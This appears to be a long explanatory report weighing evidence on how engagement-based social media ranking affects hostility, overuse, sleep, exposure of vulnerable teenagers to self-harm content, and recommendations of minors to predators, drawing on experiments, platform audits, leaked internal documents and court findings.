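Platforms would have little reason to keep hostile posts if they could remove them without losing engagement. In a 2024 paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when people saw fewer hostile posts. But these participants liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46% against 0.74%. Although these differences are too large to dismiss, they are too uncertain to establish that reducing hostile posts lowers engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news article on the published study, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes.

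In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested the effect of hiding toxic content, meaning rude, disrespectful or hostile posts and comments. According to an article by one of the researchers, ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension that hid toxic content from a randomly chosen part of the group for six weeks. The users whose toxic content was hidden saw fewer advertisements, spent less time on the platforms and were less active in other ways. What they wrote also became less toxic, so seeing hostile content seems to encourage users to write more of it.

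A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious, which doesn't mean that they want more of it. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (2024), a theoretical paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and two of his co-authors, develops this idea. In their model, a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms users, provided that it keeps them on the platform. A subscription service has no such incentive unless users depend on one another's presence, because harmful content lowers what people will pay. The platform in this model may show users harmful content even if it understands them perfectly, unlike the well-meaning platform that Kleinberg and colleagues described, which misreads its users.

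*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment in India, also linked less toxicity to less use. People shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall, and to a smaller extent because they became less likely to share the toxic posts they saw.

Poor-quality news raises the same trade-off. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) studied Reddit's politics community, where users post and comment on news articles. Moehring, who later co-wrote *Better Feeds*, measured quality by the credibility rating of each article's publisher and engagement by the number of comments.

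Popular posts rise to the top of a feed, so simply comparing posts in different positions cannot show how much position adds to their popularity. Reddit's code gave every post a score, and two posts swapped places when one score overtook the other. Posts with nearly equal scores should be similar apart from their position, so comparing them can show the effect of position. Moving from second place to first brought a post 43.6% more comments. Moehring used these estimates, together with users' past comments, to simulate feeds that Reddit had not tried.

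A personalised feed that maximised comments lowered quality for some users but not all. Users who usually commented on less credible publishers saw even more from them and commented on them more, while those who already commented on credible publishers continued to do so. An average across all users would hide much of this damage.

Moehring then simulated feeds with different ranking goals. A feed that favoured credible publishers as much as possible reduced total engagement by 5.0%. One that balanced credibility against engagement raised the credible share of the average user's comments by 6.8 percentage points and reduced engagement by only 2.0%. Removing personalisation while still ranking for engagement reduced engagement by about as much as the balanced feed but hardly improved quality. In this community, changing the ranking goal would therefore have worked better as a default than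 removing personalisation. However, the simulations are based on one kind of engagement and leave out how publishers and users might adapt over time.

### What Facebook knew

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published a note on how the company moderates content. According to Packt, a technology publisher, he said one of the biggest problems for social networks is that people, left unchecked, engage disproportionately with provocative material. He wrote that engagement rises as a post gets closer to breaking the rules, wherever the company draws the line, and even when people say afterwards that they did not like the post. Banning more content would therefore just move the problem to posts near the new line. His remedy was to show such "borderline" posts to fewer people the closer they came to breaking the rules.

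Zuckerberg illustrated this with a curve but published no data behind it. AlgorithmWatch's *Why Zuckerberg's "Independent Governance and Oversight" board is not gonna fly* treats the note as a plan for dealing with Facebook's crisis at the time, and the note does blame human nature. Even so, a company has little reason to invent a finding that its main measure of success rises with content its users dislike.

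Facebook changed its ranking formula in January 2018 to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", especially exchanges between friends and family. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. Under the new formula a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. Staff warned in internal memos that misinformation and toxicity were unusually common among reshared posts. Staff also recorded complaints from European political parties, which said they now posted more negative material because Facebook rewarded it.

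The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had once given the "angry" emoji five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. Facebook cut that weight to zero in 2020, and its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. This is closer to a test of engagement weights than anything outsiders have managed on Facebook, but the public has only press accounts of it.

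Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that month, denied that it promoted anger for profit. Zuckerberg said the company had expected the 2018 change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and had made it because research suggested it would be better for their well-being. He also said that advertisers do not want to appear next to angry content. A spokesman said that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

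Both replies may be true and still not address the memos' question of whether heavy weights on comments and reshares spread hostile posts. That could happen even if Facebook meant well and total use fell. The reply about time spent does correct a common assumption, because ranking for one kind of engagement can reduce another. *Crowding Out the Truth*, a theoretical model of this type of ranking, likewise finds a trade-off between engagement and user welfare. But the leaked documents are a selection, and a party that campaigns negatively has an obvious motive to blame the algorithm.

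### Other platforms and longer periods

The best comparisons of rankings were done on X, with American adults who agreed to install a browser extension. In the 2023 audit, 56% of participants were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a national election survey. X is also unusually political, and the audit found the clearest problem in political content.

Mosleh, Allen and Rand's *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025) analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms. When the same user shared news from both higher- and lower-quality sources, the lower-quality sources drew more engagement, even on left-leaning platforms. An engagement-based ranker would have learned from these responses, but the study didn't compare what different rankers showed. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to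 toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment with an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that held back toxic posts and very frequent posters. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

Short studies could underestimate or overestimate the effect of ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that if people learn to write the angry posts that ranking rewards, chronological feeds will also contain more angry posts, and a comparison on a single day will underestimate the effect. The algorithm also influences whom people follow. But reactions to a post may fade. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, the changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were browsing but not in the survey afterwards. Experiments that replaced the whole feed on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months found no significant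 effect on polarisation.

### Whether a hostile feed harms the user

Anger isn't always harmful. Someone who reads about a corrupt official may be right to be angry and glad to have found out. Participants in the Twitter audit reported more happiness as well as more anger from the engagement-ranked timeline, and overall they valued it slightly more. The case for harm is stronger for political posts, which made readers angrier and which they wanted less. But this evidence is self-reported, and some participants may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy reading insults.

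Colder feelings towards political opponents may damage a user's friendships and family life, but much of the harm falls on the opponents and on public debate. A legislator could reasonably want to reduce that harm, but the justification would then be protecting society, and the user's own wishes would carry less weight. In the audit, after all, ranking by users' stated preferences removed posts by their opponents but kept attacks on those opponents.

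Unreliable news can likewise harm readers even if they enjoy it and never feel worse off, for example when they act on false medical advice. Their clicks and survey answers would not reveal this harm. Moehring chose publisher credibility as a measure because advertisers, employees and policymakers care about it.

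## Do recommendations make people use apps more than they want?

The extra time people spent on Twitter with the engagement-ranked timeline was not necessarily more than they wanted, because they would also spend longer on a feed they liked better. To measure overuse, researchers also need to know how much time people would have chosen to spend if they had decided in advance.

### Bonuses and limits

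*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested whether people use apps more than they want to, in a study of 1,933 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. It defines addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that she uses it more than she would have chosen beforehand. A habit alone is not an addiction under this definition, since someone who runs every morning, for example, may not want to run less.

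Participants installed software that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, this use averaged 153 minutes a day in total. To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. If use were not habit-forming, it should have returned to normal once the payments stopped.

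| Three-week period | Use compared with people not offered the bonus |
|---|---|
| Bonus announced but not yet in force | −5 minutes a day |
| Bonus in force | −56 minutes a day |
| First period afterwards | −19 minutes a day |
| Second period afterwards | −12 minutes a day |

After the payments ended, use rose only partly back to its earlier level, as it would if the apps were habit-forming. Participants had predicted that the effect would last, yet they barely cut down before the weeks when they were paid to use the apps less, though doing so would have made those weeks easier. They seem to know that the apps are habit-forming but ignore this when deciding whether to use them.

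To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people chose their limits in advance, and most could not override a limit immediately. The tool was optional, and a person with no self-control problem would have little reason to use it. But 89% set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants spent roughly half of that time on other phone apps.

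The surveys walked participants through setting limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. But participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Those without the bonus or the limits underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, so they expected most of the overuse.

### From 22 minutes to 48

The study's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is about twice the measured effect of the limits, and the difference comes from the researchers' model of habit.

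In the model, past use builds up a stock of habit, s, that fades over time:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here x is use in one three-week period and ρ is the share of the stock that carries over to the next. Allcott and colleagues estimated from how quickly the bonus effect faded that ρ is about 0.3 and that each minute of stock adds about 1.15 minutes of use.

If temptation permanently adds one minute a day to a person's use, her habit stock grows by 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + …, or about 0.43, which adds another 0.49 minutes of use. This extra use also strengthens the habit, so the total increase eventually reaches 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes a day. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the 48 minutes.

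The calculation assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. This probably makes the estimate too low, and most of the researchers' alternative assumptions gave higher figures. It also assumes that habits respond to limits as they do to payments, which looks less sound. If lower use had weakened the habit, the effect of the limits should have grown, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy and suggest that motivation may have faded. The 22 minutes is therefore a safer figure than the 48 minutes, which is a projection.

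The effect of self-control problems also varies widely from person to person. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), puts it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People can overuse an app and still benefit greatly from it, and the original paper estimates the average loss at only about 22 cents a day.

The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and none was under 18. The study took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread across most platforms. It did not change how any feed was ranked, so the 22 minutes includes the effect of everything that makes these apps hard to stop using.

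### Wishing that everyone would leave

Even people who know what a visit to an app will be like may return only because being the one person without the app would be worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap.

In 2023, researchers asked US college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the app. They then asked how the students would value deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own.

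| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| To leave after the researchers had asked the other students to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| To have everyone leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first row compares having the app with being left out, and the third compares having it with a campus where participating students have all given it up. The difference between them is the cost of being left out, which is $79 for TikTok ($55 + $24) and $53 for Instagram. Students who did not use TikTok would also have paid an average of $65 for its users to leave.

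To check whether students were just expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps. Students still wanted to keep map apps rather than have everyone lose them.

The evidence of a trap is weaker for Instagram, where fewer than half of users would have paid for a joint deactivation and the median user would have wanted compensation. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined probably valued the apps more. The deactivation depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students, which never happened. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45% on average, so many may have treated the question as hypothetical. The researchers say their wording came close to deception.

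People can fall into this kind of trap even if they have self-control and the platform has no recommender system. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished did not exist. Some also mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. A student who stays because her friends are there would still have that reason if the feed were chronological. A recommender could make the trap worse by making users lose more when they stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues support regulating algorithms and other features that do this, but their experiment did not test any.

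### What the platforms measured

Unlike most outsiders, platforms can combine surveys with records of what people do. Cheng, Burke and Davis, who worked at Facebook, did this for 20,505 American users in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019). They counted use as problematic if a person reported both serious harm and a problem with control or preoccupation. For example, someone who "very often" lost sleep because of Facebook and felt "very little or no control" over their time there met the definition.

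By this definition, 3.1% of US users had a problem in 2018. Cheng and colleagues call the figure an upper bound because stricter definitions require harm in several parts of life. But their thresholds were fairly demanding. A user would not have met them by saying that Facebook had a "somewhat negative" effect on her life and that she had "a little control".

Facebook's later *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), an internal presentation published with notes the company added, describes an intentionally wide definition based on different questions. Facebook's *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021) says that the company's estimates varied significantly with the method. Another presentation included a finding that 30% of users felt Instagram made problematic use worse. In its notes, Facebook said that this applied only to a subset of the people surveyed,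 and that the research was not meant to measure how common the problem was.

In New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal Meta presentation from August 2022, "Late Night Use". According to the presentation, 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram in a given week showed "behaviors associated with problematic use". For 7.4%, the behaviour was late-night use at hours "likely displacing sleep for most people".

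These percentages describe behaviour over one week, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked people about harm and control. The court's account of the presentation does not specify which behaviours counted, what time counted as late, or on how many nights the behaviour had to occur. The 7.4% is also based on when most people sleep, not on how long these teenagers slept, so it might include a teenager who stayed up until 2 a.m. and slept until 11 a.m. during the holidays. The difference between 3.1% and 18.3% is not evidence that the problem is growing, because the two figures cover different apps and ages and use different measures.

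The court also says Meta's data confirm problematic use, because the 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users who use it most spend at least 290 minutes a day on it. Every app has some users who use it most, so the existence of this group doesn't show problematic use, but nearly five hours a day on one app is a lot.

Another Meta presentation, from May 2020, covered adolescent development and the company's product research. One slide had an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Meta evidently believed that notifications increased use, but the court's description of the slide includes no estimate of how much.

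### Does the extra use cost people sleep?

Scrolling at midnight probably replaces sleep. *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis, M.D., M.P.H* (2025), a review of the evidence written for plaintiffs suing Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, cites a 2016 meta-analysis of earlier studies. In it, children with a portable device in the bedroom had a 79% higher risk of sleep problems, whether or not they used it.

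Christakis suggests that a phone within reach keeps teenagers awake by making them think of likes. But families that allow phones in bedrooms may also be less strict about bedtimes. And if a phone disturbs sleep while nobody is using it, the order of the posts cannot be the direct cause.

At the New Mexico trial, the expert witness Zachary Ward estimated that 15% of the state's middle and high school students who slept less than eight hours did so because of social media. He used a 2023 student survey and adjusted for other influences it had recorded. He attributed the remaining difference between students with more and less exposure to social media to social media itself, so influences the survey didn't record could distort the result. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but the judge found it reasonable.

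The experiment with bonuses and limits avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to receive them. Both treatments made participants less likely to report losing sleep to phone use. This is good evidence that spending less time on these apps helps, although participants knew which treatment they had received and reported on their own sleep.

The 2018 Facebook survey is weaker evidence than it might seem. It found that users with problematic use were more active late at night, but losing sleep because of Facebook was one way to qualify as a problematic user.

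### The dispute over "addiction"

The DSM-5, the main diagnostic manual in American psychiatry, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no diagnosis of social media addiction. Those who use the term "social media addiction" argue that the problem resembles gambling disorder closely enough to be called an addiction. Allcott and colleagues point out that people with gambling disorder also persist despite harm and struggle to stop. Anna Lembke, who directs addiction medicine programmes at Stanford, testified in New Mexico that clinics were seeing "an explosion" of people with addictions to digital media.

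Christakis places use on a scale from casual to habitual, compulsive and addictive. He says people can usually drop a habit without withdrawal, whereas an addict keeps choosing the activity over work or company. He thinks the harm matters more than the label, since drinkers can damage their health without being alcoholics.

Cheng and colleagues avoided the word "addiction" because experts have not agreed on criteria and a diagnosis requires a clinician. They cite researchers who think the field treats common behaviour as an illness, and who doubt that signs of drug abuse, such as needing ever larger doses, apply to technology. Estimates of problematic internet use around the world have ranged from 0.3% to 38%. Heavy use may also be partly a symptom of depression or other conditions. Cheng and colleagues also found that people who reported problematic use were more likely to have seen posts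 about phone or social media addiction. Those posts may have led some people to see their own habits as a disorder, or people who were already worried may have looked for the posts.

Questionnaires can count too many people as addicted. In the survey by Allcott and colleagues, 84% of participants often or always showed at least one sign of moderate addiction. One sign was checking the phone immediately on waking, which more than 70% did. Yet 42% of participants thought they used their phones the right amount.

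Much of the disagreement comes from using "addiction" for problems of different severity. The economists' definition covers a person who spends twenty minutes a day more than she planned and is otherwise fine. A clinical definition applies only if her use harms her life. A high rate of overuse is therefore not evidence that clinical addiction is common.

### How much is due to ranking?

Some evidence suggests that ranking may not be the cause of overuse. In a survey of Facebook users, people with problematic use spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed than other users and a larger share looking at profiles. They also messaged friends more and responded to a larger share of their notifications. But they spent more time on Facebook overall, so they may still have spent more minutes in the feed. The survey also predates the spread of short recommended videos.

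In the experiment with limits, participants chose limits that would have cut their web browser use by an average of 10 minutes a day, compared with 8 for YouTube, 6 for Instagram and 20 for Facebook. Browsers open both ranked and unranked sites, so it seems that people can overuse a phone without any one feed keeping them on it.

Damon McCoy, an expert witness in New Mexico, testified that Meta internally regarded autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like" designs. He said the company had also acknowledged that algorithms that use personal data to recommend content are addictive. His testimony shows what people inside Meta thought, but not how many minutes each feature added to people's use.

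Experiments that change only the ranking can provide better evidence if they measure whether people use the app more than they want. The experiment described by Northwestern University measured enjoyment, but people can enjoy an evening of scrolling and still wish they had stopped an hour earlier.

In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to separate addictive features from engaging ones. An engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time in future, while an addictive one makes them want to restrict their time. They call for more research on this distinction.

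Suppose people spend 40 minutes a day on a chronological feed but would have chosen 35 in advance, so their overuse is 5 minutes. Engagement ranking then raises their use to 60 minutes. If they would now choose 55, the ranking has made the app better and overuse is still 5 minutes. If they would still choose 35, overuse has grown to 25 minutes. To tell these cases apart, researchers could randomly assign people to one of the two feeds, with the same scrolling, autoplay and notifications in both, and let everyone set limits for the following day. Tighter limits under engagement ranking would suggest that the ranking itself causes overuse.

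Even then, some of the extra time might not be attributable to a single feature. Christakis argues that the features work together. Ranking makes the next post harder to resist, and infinite scroll means there is always a next post. If ranking added 5 minutes to a feed that stopped after 30 posts but 20 minutes to one that never stopped, then 15 of those 20 minutes would depend on both features, and removing either would eliminate them.

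## Do recommenders steer vulnerable users towards dangerous material?

Ranking affects what users see as well as how long they stay. Twitter's ranked feed was on average only somewhat angrier than a chronological one, but an average can hide a small number of users whose feeds fill with posts about depression, self-harm or eating disorders. A feedback loop in the recommender can produce such a feed without anyone intending it.

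### How the loop works

Suppose one in twenty videos in a new user's feed is about sadness. She has had a bad week and watches those videos for 20 seconds each, compared with 10 seconds for the others. The system records the longer views and raises its prediction of how long she will watch similar videos. It then ranks them higher, so she sees more of them and lingers on more of them, which leads the system to show her still more.

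If the recommender gave each topic a share of the next batch equal to its share of her watch time in the last one, sad videos would go from 5% of her feed to 10%, then 17%, 30% and 46%. This would happen without any change in her behaviour, since she always watches a sad video for twice as long as any other. If she had instead scrolled past sad videos after 5 seconds, their share would have roughly halved after the first batch.

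Real recommenders also try out other topics and can run short of suitable videos, so the growth levels off. The loop can continue even if the user dislikes the videos. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) quotes "Luis", a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, who said that a video came back if it caught his attention, "even if you don't like it". TikTok kept showing him sad videos after his mood had lifted.

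### What test accounts were shown

In a test-account audit, researchers run fake accounts that behave in a set way and record what the platform recommends. Campaigners carried out three of the best-known audits: the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022), and Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* and its French follow-up, *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). Academics carried out two more: *#BigTech @Minors* (Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues, 2025) and *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026).

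| Audit | Accounts | Set behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 8 on TikTok, aged 13, for 30 minutes each | Watch and like videos about body image, mental health and eating disorders | First video about suicide after 2.6 minutes in the fastest case |
| Amnesty International, 2023 | 40 on TikTok, aged 13, for about 10 hours each (31 analysed) | Rewatch videos with certain words in their descriptions | Potentially harmful share rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth, in a sample from accounts interested in mental health |
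| Amnesty International, 2025 | 3 on TikTok, aged 13, run by hand for 3–4 hours each | Rewatch videos about sadness or mental health, skip the rest | Videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes on two accounts and within 3 hours on all three |
| Hilbert and colleagues | 396 on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube | Behave like an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old or a struggling 16-year-old | "Struggling" accounts got over 30% more problematic and over 70% more distressing content than other 16-year-olds |
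| Jamie and colleagues | 30 on TikTok, for 7 days | Search about depression or mental health once, then linger on mental-health videos, skip them, or treat all videos alike | Mental-health share of about 45%, 11–13% and 16–20% respectively |

The audit by Jamie and colleagues gives the clearest test of the loop. Their accounts all saw similar amounts of mental-health content on the first day, and the amounts diverged only as the accounts behaved differently. Some accounts lingered on videos, watching for an extra 25 seconds without liking or following anything. Half the accounts had first searched for help and half had searched with phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", but the type of search made little difference to how much mental-health content they saw. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that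 had searched with phrases of distress got more harmful ones. Both groups were shown harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

In 2025, Amnesty International also ran 12 automated accounts. Some were controls that watched only harmless videos, and the others replayed parts of the viewing history of an account that a researcher had run by hand. When sad videos that the researcher's account had rewatched made up 4.9% of the replayed history, almost 13% of the next recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were sad. The jump from 4.9% to 13% is overstated, because the first figure leaves out sad videos that the researcher had skipped by mistake, while the second counts every sad video recommended. The rise from 13% to 16% avoids this problem and is still consistent with the feedback loop. Replaying videos about self-harm changed the recommendations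 less.

TikTok has told European regulators that it prevents concentrated runs of videos on topics such as sadness and hopelessness. But in the three accounts run by hand, mental-health videos filled almost the whole feed within 20 minutes, and the researchers saw no sign that TikTok was breaking them up.

These videos seem to spread because personalisation matches them to people who will watch them, not because they are popular with everyone. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) analysed short videos from the Hilbert audit and found that unsafe ones drew less engagement than others. In the French audit, self-harm videos also had fewer views, likes and comments than harmless ones. A feed that showed everyone the same most-liked videos would therefore be unlikely to include them.

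The best-known claim in *Deadly by Design* is less well supported. Four of its accounts had usernames containing "loseweight", and TikTok showed them 12 times as many self-harm and suicide videos as the other four (74 against 6). The Center for Countering Digital Hate concluded that TikTok identifies vulnerable users and capitalises on them. But while the "loseweight" accounts saw more eating-disorder videos (35 against 29), they saw far fewer about body image (17 against 87), which is odd if TikTok had treated the names as a sign of worry about weight. With only four accounts in each group, it seems more likely that a few early videos led TikTok to recommend different material to different accounts, and the feedback loop then increased the differences.

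### Unrealistic behaviour and broad definitions

TikTok dismissed *Deadly by Design*, saying the researchers hadn't used the app as typical users do. Some academics have similar concerns about test accounts. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai, warns that platforms easily spot naive fake accounts, which yield unrepresentative data as a result.

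The best evidence for TikTok's objection comes from Amnesty International. Some of its 2023 accounts rewatched videos about pets, comedy, travel and other general interests as well as mental-health videos. Mental-health videos made up less than 1% of these accounts' feeds in the United States and at most 1.4% in Kenya. The general interests had three times as many search terms as mental health, and probably far more matching videos, so they may have obscured the accounts' interest in mental health. Still, an unhappy teenager who also likes football may have more in common with these accounts than with the ones that made headlines.

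The automated accounts were also unrealistic in ways that could have understated the effect. They never searched, liked or followed, and they recognised relevant videos only by the words in their descriptions. When researchers ran accounts by hand, the feeds changed much faster. On one account in the Philippines, 58% of recommendations from the twelfth minute onwards were about anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide and were classed as potentially harmful. An audit can show how a recommender responds to a given pattern of behaviour, which is what a regulator needs to know about the design, but not how many teenagers behave that way.

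The other objection is that auditors define "harmful" too broadly, and the 2023 Amnesty audit bears this out. Reviewers classified 540 videos from four accounts and judged 147 of them (27%) potentially harmful:

| Type of video | Number | Share of the 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal experience of anxiety, depression or self-harm, without romanticising it | 68 | 13% |
| People in distress, or dramatic accounts of suffering | 45 | 8% |
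| Loneliness as deserved, or self-harm and suicidal thoughts as inescapable | 12 | 2% |
| Misinformation about mental health | 2 | 0.4% |
| Romanticising or trivialising depression, self-harm or suicide | 15 | 3% |
| Plans, instructions or encouragement for self-harm or suicide | 5 | 1% |

Nearly half of the "potentially harmful" videos showed people describing their own difficulties, which might comfort a lonely viewer. The last two rows, which almost anyone would want to keep from a depressed 13-year-old, total 20 videos, or about 4%. Amnesty replies that its concern is the cumulative effect of a feed with little else in it. That concern is reasonable, but it is a hypothesis about how viewers react, which fake accounts can't test.

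The academic audits have similar weaknesses. In the Hilbert data, "problematic" meant unsuitable for children under 13 by film-rating standards, which is a poor test of what endangers a 16-year-old. "Distressing" included videos that invite viewers to compare themselves with others. Jamie and colleagues counted "toxic positivity", or relentless cheerfulness, as a harm, and it was one of the two most common types. They also labelled videos using a language model that agreed only moderately with a human about which ones were harmful. Such errors matter less when comparing accounts, because the same model labelled all the videos.

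Broad coding therefore weakens the headline percentages more than it weakens the evidence for the loop, which depends on how exposure changes with behaviour. Platforms also change, which is a more difficult problem. In 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok, and the title of their paper includes the phrase "poor reproducibility and short-term validity".

### What real teenagers see

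A survey of children's exposure on six platforms, Molly Rose Foundation's *Children's Exposure to Suicide, Self-Harm, and Eating Disorder Content on Social Media* (2026), found that 22% had seen content about feeling hopeless, despairing or suicidal, and 10% had seen content that encourages or promotes eating disorders. Exposure to a few of the most dangerous types had fallen slightly since the previous year. Such figures cover exposure from every source, including posts that children searched for or received from friends, and not only recommendations.

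Platforms can examine what their users were shown. In October 2025 Reuters described an internal study in which Meta asked 1,149 teenagers, during the 2023–24 school year, how often they had felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Meta's researchers then reviewed samples of what those teenagers had seen over three months. They classed some posts as "eating disorder adjacent", such as those dwelling on body parts or judging body types. These posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of what the others saw.

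This study avoids the main weakness of the audits because the teenagers and their feeds were real. But as Meta's researchers acknowledged, it cannot establish whether the posts made the teenagers unhappy. Teenagers who were already unhappy may have lingered on such posts or followed the accounts that publish them, and the loop would then produce the same gap even if the posts did no harm. Both may have happened, in which case the loop would make an existing problem worse. Meta could test whether the posts do harm by showing fewer of them to a random half of such teenagers and asking the same question again some months later.

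A Meta presentation from June 2023, which the New Mexico First Judicial District Court quotes, suggests that the loop could be stronger for teenagers. It stated that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms", meaning the parts of the value model that reward predicted engagement, and that teenagers have "worse integrity experiences" than adults, "integrity" being the industry's word for keeping harmful content and behaviour off a platform. The court does not explain why engagement counted for more. Meta may have given these terms larger weights for teenagers, or teenagers may like and comment more readily, which would raise the predicted probabilities and enlarge the terms even if the weights were identical. The quoted passages also do not claim that the ranking caused the worse experiences.

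### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, examined what she had seen online and heard evidence from Meta and Pinterest executives. In the six months before her death, she had liked, shared or saved about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them, roughly twelve a day, were about depression, self-harm or suicide. A Meta executive told the inquest that the content was "nuanced and complicated" and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online.

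Walker concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content", and he declined to record a verdict of suicide. He found that the content had contributed to her death in a "more than minimal" way, and that the platforms' algorithms had led to binges of images, videos and text, some of which she had not asked for.

A coroner can trace one person's history in detail and examine whether online material played a part in it, which statistics cannot do. Walker's findings make it hard to argue that the loop is harmless for everyone. They concern a girl who was already depressed, and average effects are least informative about users like her. But Walker could not compare Molly with an otherwise identical girl who used a different feed. His conclusion concerned the content as a whole, and he did not have to decide whether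 she would have lived if Instagram had ranked posts differently.

Roughly 13% of the posts Molly liked, shared or saved concerned these subjects. The campaign group Amnesty also misleadingly compares this figure with the higher shares in its test accounts' feeds, though the share in Molly's own feed could have been higher or lower than 13%.

In lawsuits from 2022, bereaved parents in the United States argued that TikTok's "For You" feed had promoted the "blackout challenge", a choking dare, to children who then died attempting it. The lawsuits concerned at least seven deaths. TikTok replied that the challenge was older than the app and had never been a trend there. If the feed did show the dare to a child who had not looked for it, a single video could be enough to cause harm, with little need for a feedback loop.

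### Recommending people to one another

Recommenders also suggest accounts to follow, and the person at risk may not be the one whose behaviour trains the system. In June 2019 Meta tested what Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse. According to the New Mexico court, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to them were teenagers. According to the internal document, users who followed minors' accounts would be recommended similar accounts and photos of teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote in an internal chat that one feature, People You May Know, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules.

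We cannot judge how far the algorithm singled out teenagers for these men and women without knowing how often it recommended teenagers to other adults, and the court does not give that figure. The mechanism is fairly clear, though. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including when that interest is "little girls".

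The theory that engagement is a poor guide to what users value does not explain this harm. When a predator follows children's accounts, his behaviour accurately reflects his preferences, so a recommender based on his considered wishes could be just as dangerous as one based on his clicks. A chronological feed would not necessarily help, because a platform can change the order of posts and still suggest the same accounts. Protecting the child requires limiting which accounts the system may recommend, whatever either user's feed is optimised for.

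## Does engagement-driven social media harm young people's mental health?

The inquest into Molly Russell's death concerned one girl. To measure how social media affects young people in general, researchers would ideally assign its use at random. But nearly all the large experiments that do this involve adults, so the best evidence about young people comes from participants aged 18 to 24.

### Paying people to leave

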